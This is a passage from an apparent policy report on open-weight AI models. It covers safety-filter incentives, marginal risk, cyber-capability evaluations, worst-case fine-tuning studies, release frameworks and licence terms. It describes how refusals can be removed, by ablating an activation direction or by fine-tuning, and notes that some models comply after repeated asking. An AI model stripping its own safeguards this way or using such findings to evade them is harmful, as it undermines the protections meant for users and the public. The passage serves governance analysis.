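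Commercial pressure could also lead builders to choose loose rules. Suppose a message has probability p of leading to harm, a wrong refusal costs c_r and a missed harm costs c_h. If the company bears only a share s of the cost of harm, it saves money by blocking the message when

p × s × c_h > (1 − p) × c_r,

which means that its threshold is

p = c_r / (c_r + s × c_h).

Suppose a missed harm does 99 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. A company that bore all of the damage would block any message with more than a 1% chance of harm. If it bore only a tenth of the damage from missed harms, it would block messages only when the chance exceeded about 9%. Legal liability and bad publicity increase the share that the company bears.

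The original developer has its own bias. A scandal in any product can damage its name, but it loses almost nothing when the pharmacy turns away a worried parent, so it may choose rules that are too strict for most products. It is unclear which bias is worse, since nobody seems to have compared a large number of builders' policies with the original developers' defaults. Some buyers seem to reward strictness. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models are popular with businesses partly because of their reputation for stronger safety controls. But those businesses mostly want to protect themselves and may care less about harm to people outside the company.

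### Censorship

A policy-reading model will apply harmful rules as well as good ones. A government or a forum owner could define criticism of officials as a violation, and the model would find it in messages that a list of banned words would miss. The censor could then target a new subject by editing the policy, without retraining the model. ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. This protects a small community from losing its moderation tool, but it also prevents anyone from taking the model away from a censor.

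Defenders of such tools can reply that censors already have keyword lists, human moderators and conventional classifiers, so the new tools mainly make censorship cheaper and more precise. Fixed rules can also suppress political speech, as the refusal rates for history and politics in *SSP-Bench* show, and the people affected can't edit them. It matters a great deal whether people can leave, because a forum member who dislikes the rules can join another forum, but someone whose government filters every platform can't avoid them. How to weigh the two cases is a question of values, and there is little evidence on how often censors use the new tools.

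### Shared errors

If many products rely on one safety model, they may all make the same mistakes. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used open model can cause failures in many products at once. Developers can write different rules for each product, but the same model still interprets them. If gpt-oss-safeguard misunderstands a Welsh phrase for suicide, it will probably do so for every pharmacy that uses it.

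Research on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending calls this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that systems built from the same components tend to exclude the same people. For a safety filter, the harm depends on what people are trying to do. Suppose each of three products wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests of a certain kind. A customer who tries all three gets refused everywhere with probability

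- 0.1³ = 0.1% if their errors are independent,
- 10% if they always make the same errors.

Now suppose each product misses 10% of harmful requests, and an attacker needs only one of the three to fail. The attacker succeeds with probability

- 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if their errors are independent,
- 10% if they always make the same errors.

A shared tool is therefore worse for the customer but can be better against this attacker. It becomes dangerous when someone finds a message that reliably gets past it, because that message will work on all three products.

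Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about how bad monoculture is. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it raises the risk of people being excluded everywhere. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on how analysts define independent errors and which models and questions they include. For example, many models may get the same question wrong because it is hard. A good test of the objection would compare several safety models on the same real messages and account for how difficult each message is.

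### Blame

Publishing a tool may also help the original developer pass responsibility on to the developers who use it. OpenAI released its teen policies while it faced lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT, as The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* pointed out. The company called the policies a starting point, said they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies, and wrote that developers are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. Nolan reports a different suspicion, that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard to match Anthropic's reputation with business customers.

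The timing doesn't prove either motive, and a company can act from self-interest and still publish something useful. OpenAI's claim about who understands the risks is partly true. The pharmacy company knows its customers better than OpenAI does, but it can't know what was in the model's training data or how easily further training weakens the refusals. A fair division would leave the original developer responsible for what only it can do, such as filtering that data, testing the model against tampering and reporting known weaknesses. Casper and colleagues caution that long supply chains make it hard to tell who is accountable for harm, and the law may divide the responsibility differently.

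### Between fixed rules and free choice

Most people would choose something between fixed rules for every product and no common rules at all. Four compromises are possible, and a product could combine them.

The first is a safe default that developers can relax. The pharmacy company would start with a classifier that blocks medical advice and then allow questions about doses. The default has to cause few false alarms, or developers will switch it off entirely. The maker should also publish error rates for each setting, because a relaxed version can miss far more harmful content, as Qwen3Guard's two modes show. Only the company's software should be able to relax a rule, and it must check who the user is first. Campbell and colleagues found that a claim typed into the conversation can have the opposite effect, and if models did believe such claims, attackers would make them.

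Another option is a fixed minimum with adjustable rules above it. A product would block any message that either the minimum or its own policy forbids, so its false alarms would include those of both. If the minimum wrongly blocked 2% of harmless messages, the pharmacy would lose those messages whatever its own policy allowed. The minimum therefore has to be narrow and very precise, and it should cover only subjects where context hardly matters. Sexual material involving children is an obvious candidate. Instructions for suicide seem to be another, but a filter for them could also block a question about the highest safe dose of paracetamol.

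Someone also has to enforce the minimum safety rules. A hosting company can do so on its own servers, but anyone who runs the weights privately can remove them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* states that the models come with a usage policy as well as a permissive licence. The policy sets minimum rules, but no software on the user's machine checks that they are followed. Enforcing them against unwilling people would require law or hosting platforms, and even these could cover only some of the copies.

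Shared policy templates require less agreement. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation that advised on OpenAI's teen policies, says that many developers start from scratch and that the templates help to set a "safety floor". Builders can edit the templates, so they set a floor only for those who keep them. A good template would come with labelled test messages, results for several safety models and a list of assumptions that builders must check, such as the strength of a tablet. It would also need an owner who updates it and tells users what has changed. No one has yet tested whether templates make products safer than policies that builders write themselves.

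Community-made standards would go further by giving people other than the original developer a say in the rules. Hugging Face proposes shared lists of risks, benchmarks made with communities, public registries of safeguards, and tests that include ordinary users as well as experts. This work takes money and staff, and if AI companies pay for it, they may gain influence over the results. The process must also reach people who rarely join technical projects, such as pharmacists, teachers and patients.

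A registry of safety policies would also need a way to handle lasting disagreement. For example, pharmacists may want an assistant to state the dangerous dose of paracetamol, while suicide-prevention groups may object. The registry could publish both policies, with the reasons and test results for each, and let each company choose one and explain its choice. ROOST already runs a public repository where people can contribute and revise policies, but a correction there protects a product's users only after the product's developer adopts it.

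## Whether to release the weights when safeguards can be removed

An original developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Before release, it therefore has to judge the model as others could modify it, with the refusals trained away and no filters around it. The debate is mainly about the most capable models, which can find flaws in software or help plan laboratory work. A small model like the pharmacy's raises few such concerns.

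### The benefits claimed for release

Research provides some of the clearest evidence for releasing weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open weights with several discoveries about how shallow refusals are, including that people can remove them by changing a single direction in a model's activations. Researchers who could only send requests to a hosted service could not have studied refusals this closely. A developer could instead give the weights only to vetted researchers, which Thinking Machines suggests as one stage of a release, but the developer would then choose its own critics. Tse and colleagues argue that public weights let regulators, civil society and independent researchers check a company's claims.

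Releasing the weights makes privacy easier to achieve, because a company can keep its customers' messages on its own machines only if it has the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost often limit what people can use.

Open models are often cheaper too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). At the makers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are as attractive to attackers as to security testers. Open models also help new companies catch up. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, in the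 last phase of training its own model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Open weights let people improve a model in languages that its maker neglected. On a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba. OpenAI's closed o3 scored 78.0% in Yoruba, so Yoruba speakers would at first have been better off with the closed model. But because the weights of gpt-oss are open, a Nigerian university could train it further on Yoruba text without asking OpenAI.

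Releasing the weights gives both security teams and attackers a model that no provider can filter or switch off. Such a model helped Hugging Face when hosted models refused to analyse the July attack on its systems. Thinking Machines is unsure which side gains more. Defenders may find and patch a flaw first, but attackers can still exploit it on any unpatched system.

Supporters also say that open weights spread power beyond a few companies. Open weights have helped Chinese developers compete with American ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or even overtaken foreign models. But most new derivatives are now built on one Chinese company's Qwen models, so power may be concentrating there instead. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing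 threat to US national security, and notes that anyone in the world can download these systems.

### What the developer gives up

Publishing the weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, ban accounts and fix every copy. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one machine
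- professional teams, who can retrain all its weights
- well-resourced groups, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to the original developer's.

A release reaches all four groups at once, and the more skilled ones can help the rest by publishing versions without safeguards.

A model's size offers some protection against misuse, because large models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, TechInformed reports. Even at four bits per weight, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This protection weakens as smaller models improve and as more companies rent out access to large ones.

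Built-in refusals offer less protection. Recent open models rarely refused requests in AISI's security tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when testers asked again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

After release, the developer can look for misuse only indirectly. It can study modified versions on public platforms, incident reports from others, and abuse of similar hosted services, but it cannot see private copies. People who run a model themselves can also leave out the hidden marks that a hosted service may add to its text or images, which makes deepfakes harder to trace.

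Because release is permanent, there can be good reason to wait. Suppose that m months of further testing would reveal a dangerous flaw if the model has one. The flaw exists with probability p and would cause harm h once the weights were public, and each month of delay loses benefits b. The developer should wait if

p × h > m × b.

If releasing the weights brings 10 units of benefit a month, a four-month delay loses 40 units. A 5% chance of a 1,000-unit harm is an expected loss of 50 units, so waiting is better. At 3%, the expected loss is 30 units, so the developer should release the weights. Nobody has reliable estimates of how likely or how large the most severe harms are, so developers mostly compare a new model with what people can already use.

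### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't.

If a new model can do only what a search engine or an older open model already can, its marginal risk is close to zero. Tse and colleagues say that measuring marginal risk helps to settle arguments about open-weight safety, but that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

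The result depends heavily on which baseline the developer chooses. A new open model may be no more capable than existing closed models and still add risk, because users of closed models face filters and account bans. Existing open models are the fairer baseline for an attacker who wants to avoid being monitored. Benefits also need to be measured against a baseline. If an equally good open model already exists, another one adds little risk but also little privacy or research access.

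A more serious objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer considers it safe to publish a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. If the best open model starts at 40%, seven releases could raise the best score to 61% without any developer breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI's own researchers gave this warning in their study of gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues repeat it.

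An absolute limit would solve this problem. For example, developers could agree never to publish a model that scores above 60%. But once one company has published a model that scores 65%, a second company that withholds a model scoring 62% gives up the benefits of publishing it and prevents little harm. An absolute limit therefore works much better if most leading developers accept it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

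AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two open models and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

| Open model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Gap between release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, about equal | 4 months |
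| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack on a company network | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | 7 months |

The short tasks test single skills, such as finding a weakness in a website. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. Its simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

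Kimi K3 arrived the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the American models did in 20 of the tasks, but it still outperformed GLM-5.2.

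Other measures suggest faster progress. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Hugging Face's autumn survey put the gap in general performance between open and closed models at two to five months.

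Open models can trail closed ones by only months and still be much less capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. If the lag had stayed at four to seven months, an open model would have matched that jump between August and November. AISI did not make this projection itself, and its figures cover only security, so they don't show how far open models trail in biology.

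Both sides can cite the four-to-seven-month figure. Supporters of release can argue that withholding a model delays access to its abilities by only a few months, because somebody else will soon publish one as good. Critics can reply that those months matter because software makers can use closed models to find and patch flaws before attackers can use equally capable open models without monitoring. A company that needs six months to update its systems would have had enough time under the 2025 gap, but may not now.

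A developer that publishes a model weaker than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can easily show that it adds little security risk. The developer of the strongest open model can't, because releasing that model shortens the time defenders have to prepare.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger version (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had skilled staff, strong training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not train such a model from scratch.

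The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology and another in computer security.

The biology tests covered steps at which an attacker would be likely to get stuck, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves. For security, the researchers used puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated networks. They compared the altered models with several others:

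| Compared with | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it led by a point; about equal on four outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding errors in procedures | Not tested |

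The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that model below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

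To assess marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored close to gpt-oss. The altered version of gpt-oss led DeepSeek-R1 by about 3 to 5 points on the outside tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

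The researchers didn't give the rival models the same training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. A determined attacker might also have got more out of the model than they did, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on biology. Multiple-choice and written tests can't show whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory.

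METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR counts eight. OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see gpt-oss's scores but not how close they came to counting as High.

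METR also points out that the study left out one way a dangerous ability could become available by accident. A biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result. The original developer could not stop this second release.

Developers can reuse the study's method but not its conclusion, because the closed and open models it compared all date from 2025 and much stronger ones exist now. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

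### Release rules in 2026

DeepSeek now has some of the most detailed published rules for releasing weights. This is a marked change, since the company appears to have released its earlier V3.2 model without safety testing it first, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its new policy. The company now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, ChinaTechNews reports, so a model cleared for the website may still not be approved for download.

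DeepSeek tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the company plans to publish the weights, it repeats the tests without its service-side safeguards.

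TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company then puts the model in one of three tiers separately for each risk area, ignoring overall benchmark rankings.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
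| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse the risk against red lines, apply safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and get the committee's approval |

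程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, at L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The borders between the tiers move as other companies publish models, so a model that belongs in L3 today could fall to L2 and then L1 without changing. L1 is therefore a test of marginal risk, and its weakness is that small increases in risk add up. DeepSeek's staff have to record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, but this requirement doesn't by itself stop a release.

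Outsiders may also find the L3 safety margin hard to check, since DeepSeek documents it internally. 程 asks how the company will quantify the margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

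The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote together, sorts models by risk into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards or trains the model to do harm. The developer publishes the weights with the usual documentation.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards. The developer releases the model in stages, limits access to vetted people, or offers it as a hosted service while it assesses the weights.
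- Red: the model crosses a red line in an area such as biological or cyber risk. The developer suspends the release.

The developer places a model in a zone by considering what it could do after modification, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too risky this year could therefore be acceptable next year if hospitals and power companies have fixed their systems by then. The framework relies on an overall judgment and sets no score for each factor, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Unlike DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases that risk.

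The framework's example of staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights removes every control the earlier stages had, so staged release reduces risk only if partners fix the flaws they find before then and the developer is willing to stop the release. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the account is weak evidence of how well the staged release worked.

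Thinking Machines similarly says that a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Its stages include access for vetted defenders, monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model while the company can still watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, hired four outside organisations and trained versions that no longer refused. It found that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input would make harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling skipped most of the stages. Axios reported that its full weights were available when the company announced it in July 2026, while those of Inkling-Small had to wait for further testing. Thinking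 Machines calls its approach a high-level framework and has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

The four approaches differ most in how they test a model without its safeguards and in what would make the developer hold back.

| Approach | Test without safeguards | Main reason to withhold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Refusals trained away, with extra training in biology and security | "High" capability, by thresholds it has not published |
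| DeepSeek | Service-side safeguards switched off | Unacceptable remaining risk, or no documented margin at L3 |
| Tse and colleagues | Fine-tuning and other tampering, recommended | A model crosses a red line |
| Thinking Machines | Refusals trained away | Material risk beyond existing open models |

DeepSeek's required test is weaker than OpenAI's, at least as TechNode and 赵 describe it. The test switches off the server's filters but leaves the model's own refusals in place, and an attacker can train those away. A model could score well on DeepSeek's test because it refuses harmful requests, then become dangerous after a few hours of fine-tuning.

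Governments can also block a release. Tech Policy Press points out that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from being released, and infers from their release that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

### Whether companion safety tools should count

A developer that publishes a safety classifier with its model might argue that the two together are safer than the weights alone. How much safer depends on the threat. Let A be the expected harm from honest products and D the harm from people who run the model themselves to do damage. If builders use the classifier for a share u of the risky traffic, and it stops a share r of the harm there, the total is

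A × (1 − u × r) + D.

If 40% of honest products use the classifier and it prevents 80% of the harm they would otherwise cause, harm from honest products falls by 32%. Harm from deliberate misuse doesn't change, because people who want to do damage will leave the classifier out. Nobody seems to have measured what share of honest products use it, so the 40% is only a guess.

| Threat | Should a companion safety tool count? |
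|---|---|
| An honest product gives a harmful answer by accident | Yes, to the extent that builders use it |
| A customer tries to misuse a builder's hosted product | Partly, because a skilled customer may get past it |
| An AI agent takes a harmful action in an honest product | Partly, though strict permissions are more reliable |
| Somebody runs a private copy to commit fraud | No |
| A professional team retrains the model for cyberattacks or weapons | No |

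Tse and colleagues broadly agree, and add that such tools can deter unsophisticated users and give builders a starting point. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI likewise says some builders will need extra safeguards to match the protection of its hosted products.

A safety tool released with the model can be a good reason to prefer one release plan to another when the main concern is everyday harm, such as bad advice to someone in distress. The developer should ignore the tool when deciding whether a model's biology or cyberattack capabilities make it too dangerous to release. If the model is safe enough only with its filter on, the developer should keep it on a hosted service.

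The developer can still publish the filter, because its benefit doesn't depend on releasing any particular assistant model. The pharmacy company, for example, could use gpt-oss-safeguard to check an assistant built on Qwen. But a large policy-reading model needs its own release test, because people can retrain it like any other model. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss-safeguard was probably small, since the general models it came from had been public for almost three months.

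## What licences, use policies and model cards ask of builders

Original developers can attach three kinds of document to the weights they publish. A licence gives people permission to copy, change and share a model, usually on conditions. An acceptable use policy forbids certain uses, and a model card only provides information about the model.

Before the pharmacy company chooses a model, it needs to know whether it may charge for a product built on the model, whether it may use the model to answer medical questions, and how the model did in safety tests. The answers are often in separate places, so a builder who reads only the download page can miss some. *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses* (Gupta, 2025) points out that the choice of licence can also determine whether researchers may publish a derivative or later commercialise their work.

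### The terms of current models

Many original developers release their work under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences for open-source software. Both let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work. People who pass it on must include the licence and keep the copyright notices, and under Apache they must also mark the files they changed. Apache also grants patent rights, but anyone who files a patent suit over the work loses them. Neither licence restricts what people use the work for, and both disclaim liability if it fails.

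Some developers add a separate use policy to a standard licence, and others write their own licence. The table draws partly on *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main policies.

| Model | Licence | Where the limits on use are | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None in the licence |
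| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Separate policy | Obey the law |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Separate policy that the model cards don't mention | Illegal and harmful uses; conditions on health, legal and financial advice |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | Policy that forms part of the licence | Illegal, harmful and deceptive uses; running critical infrastructure |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | The licence itself | Illegal and harmful uses; some medical and legal uses |

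OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss is two sentences long and requires only that users "comply with all applicable law", which the pharmacy company already has to do.

Alibaba's policy would affect the company much more. The *Usage Policy* on Alibaba's terms site covers "open-source models" as well as hosted services. It forbids using them for treatment recommendations or patient care "without professional oversight by licensed professionals", and requires a qualified person to review the output before anyone relies on it for a high-risk decision. If every answer about a dose counted as a high-risk decision, reviewing 100,000 answers at three minutes each would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours. If pharmacists only need to write the rules and review flagged messages, the company already complies. The policy doesn't define "oversight", so the company would have to ask Alibaba or a lawyer what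 it requires.

Llama's terms are the most detailed. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* page contains the licence, which makes the use policy part of the agreement. A company also needs separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains the other duties:

- A builder who distributes a product based on Llama must include the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". Mentioning Llama only on the last page of a four-page article would not be enough.
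- A builder who uses the output of Llama 3.1 or a later version to train another model, and then distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama". The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbid such training altogether.
- An electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid, but it may use it for work unrelated to operating the grid.

Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case.

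The Llama 4 policy also withholds rights to the multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the European Union, according to a copy kept by AboutCode, a project that catalogues software licences. The Decoder reported that Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act. A pharmacy company in Dublin could not build on these models, but a competitor in London could, and could sell the finished product in Dublin.

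Responsible-AI licences, such as the one for Stable Diffusion, are meant to keep restrictions in place when a model is modified and shared. According to the copy held by AboutCode, people may release a derivative under different terms, but those terms must include at least the same limits on use.

Some developers dislike custom terms. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed Meta's "clean" Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, described the new terms as free of commercial restrictions (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). But two months later Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many, but not all, developers use the model for free.

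Builders have to check each model's terms separately. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (Laurent, 2026) reports that there were at least eight major vendors in September 2026 and that no two had identical licensing. A derivative model can also carry several sets of terms. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models DeepSeek started from. Builders who rent a model from a hosting company still have to check its terms. Databricks, for example, tells its customers that they are responsible for complying with the licences and use policies of the models it offers.

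### What 500 model cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The last figure leaves out Alibaba's policy because neither Qwen's model cards nor its licences refer to it. Counting it would add Qwen's 96 models, raising the total to 202 of the 500, or 40.4%. The higher figure is a better guide to how many models have a policy somewhere, while the lower one is a better guide to what a builder would learn from the model card.

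Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety information, using keywords for twelve risk categories from NIST, the American standards agency. They found terms for information security in 288 cards, terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256, and terms for harmful bias in 183.

Half is probably too high an estimate for the share of popular models whose cards discuss such weapons, because the keyword list includes common words. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the weapons category. "Capabilities" and "availability" both count towards information security, "interact" towards risks in how people use AI, and "synthetic" towards abusive content. A card that mentions "improved reasoning capabilities" would count as covering both weapons and security, even if the developer had tested the model for neither.

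The 75.2% appears to come from the same keyword search, so the share of cards with useful safety information is probably much lower. A keyword match doesn't show whether the developer ran a test, what the result was or whether it still holds. A vague warning that the model "may generate harmful content" counts as much as a page of results. The search could also miss information in a separate technical report, but so would a builder who reads only the card.

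Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety terms in its card (R² below 0.01). The number varied more by developer, with many terms in cards from Meta and Google and few in Qwen's. The pharmacy company therefore can't treat popularity as a sign of good documentation.

Other reviews found gaps that a keyword search would miss. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, judged the Llama 4 model card adequate but found no datasheet, a document describing the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta no credit for disclosing which public datasets are behind Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave Alibaba no credit for disclosing which products' user data it trains on.

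### How firmly use policies bind

An original developer can try to enforce a use policy under copyright law, as a condition of the licence, or under contract law, as terms the builder agreed to. Chae and colleagues doubt that either works well.

Apache 2.0 leaves little room to enforce a use policy through copyright. It grants broad rights, and its conditions for redistributing the work don't include obeying such a policy. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides a policy published beside it. They also cite section 9 as showing that users don't have to accept the licence, but section 9 in the text they reprint is about warranties that a distributor may offer. Their main argument doesn't depend on this citation.

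A court might still read the two documents as a single offer. OpenAI describes the permissions for gpt-oss as "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". That reading would change little for gpt-oss users, because the policy only requires people to obey the law. For Qwen, it could mean that the pharmacy company has to follow Alibaba's rules on healthcare.

Meta avoids this conflict by including the policy in Llama's licence, so a builder who breaks the policy can lose the licence. There is a precedent in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), where a US appeals court held that a programmer could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of an open-source software licence.

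That route works only if weights are under copyright, which is unclear. Weights are computed by a training program, not written by people as software is. Chae and colleagues consider copyright in weights unlikely because it requires a human author, though no court has settled the question. If they are right, nobody needs a copyright licence to copy a model, and losing one would make little difference.

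Contract law doesn't depend on copyright, but it requires agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another US appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that a shopping website had merely linked to. A builder who clicks to accept Llama's licence before downloading would struggle to deny agreeing to it, but somebody who gets a compressed copy from a stranger may never have seen the terms. Under an older Qwen licence, preserved by AboutCode, using the model counts as acceptance, but someone unaware of a condition can still argue that they never agreed to it.

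The developer also has to discover the violation. Meta states that it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model produces, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. Alibaba's policy lists warnings, content removal and account restrictions as penalties, but these have little effect on someone running a private copy. Meta and OpenAI invite the public to report violations, but someone who sees a harmful answer may not know which model produced it. The "Built with Llama" label would help, but a person using Llama for fraud is unlikely to display it.

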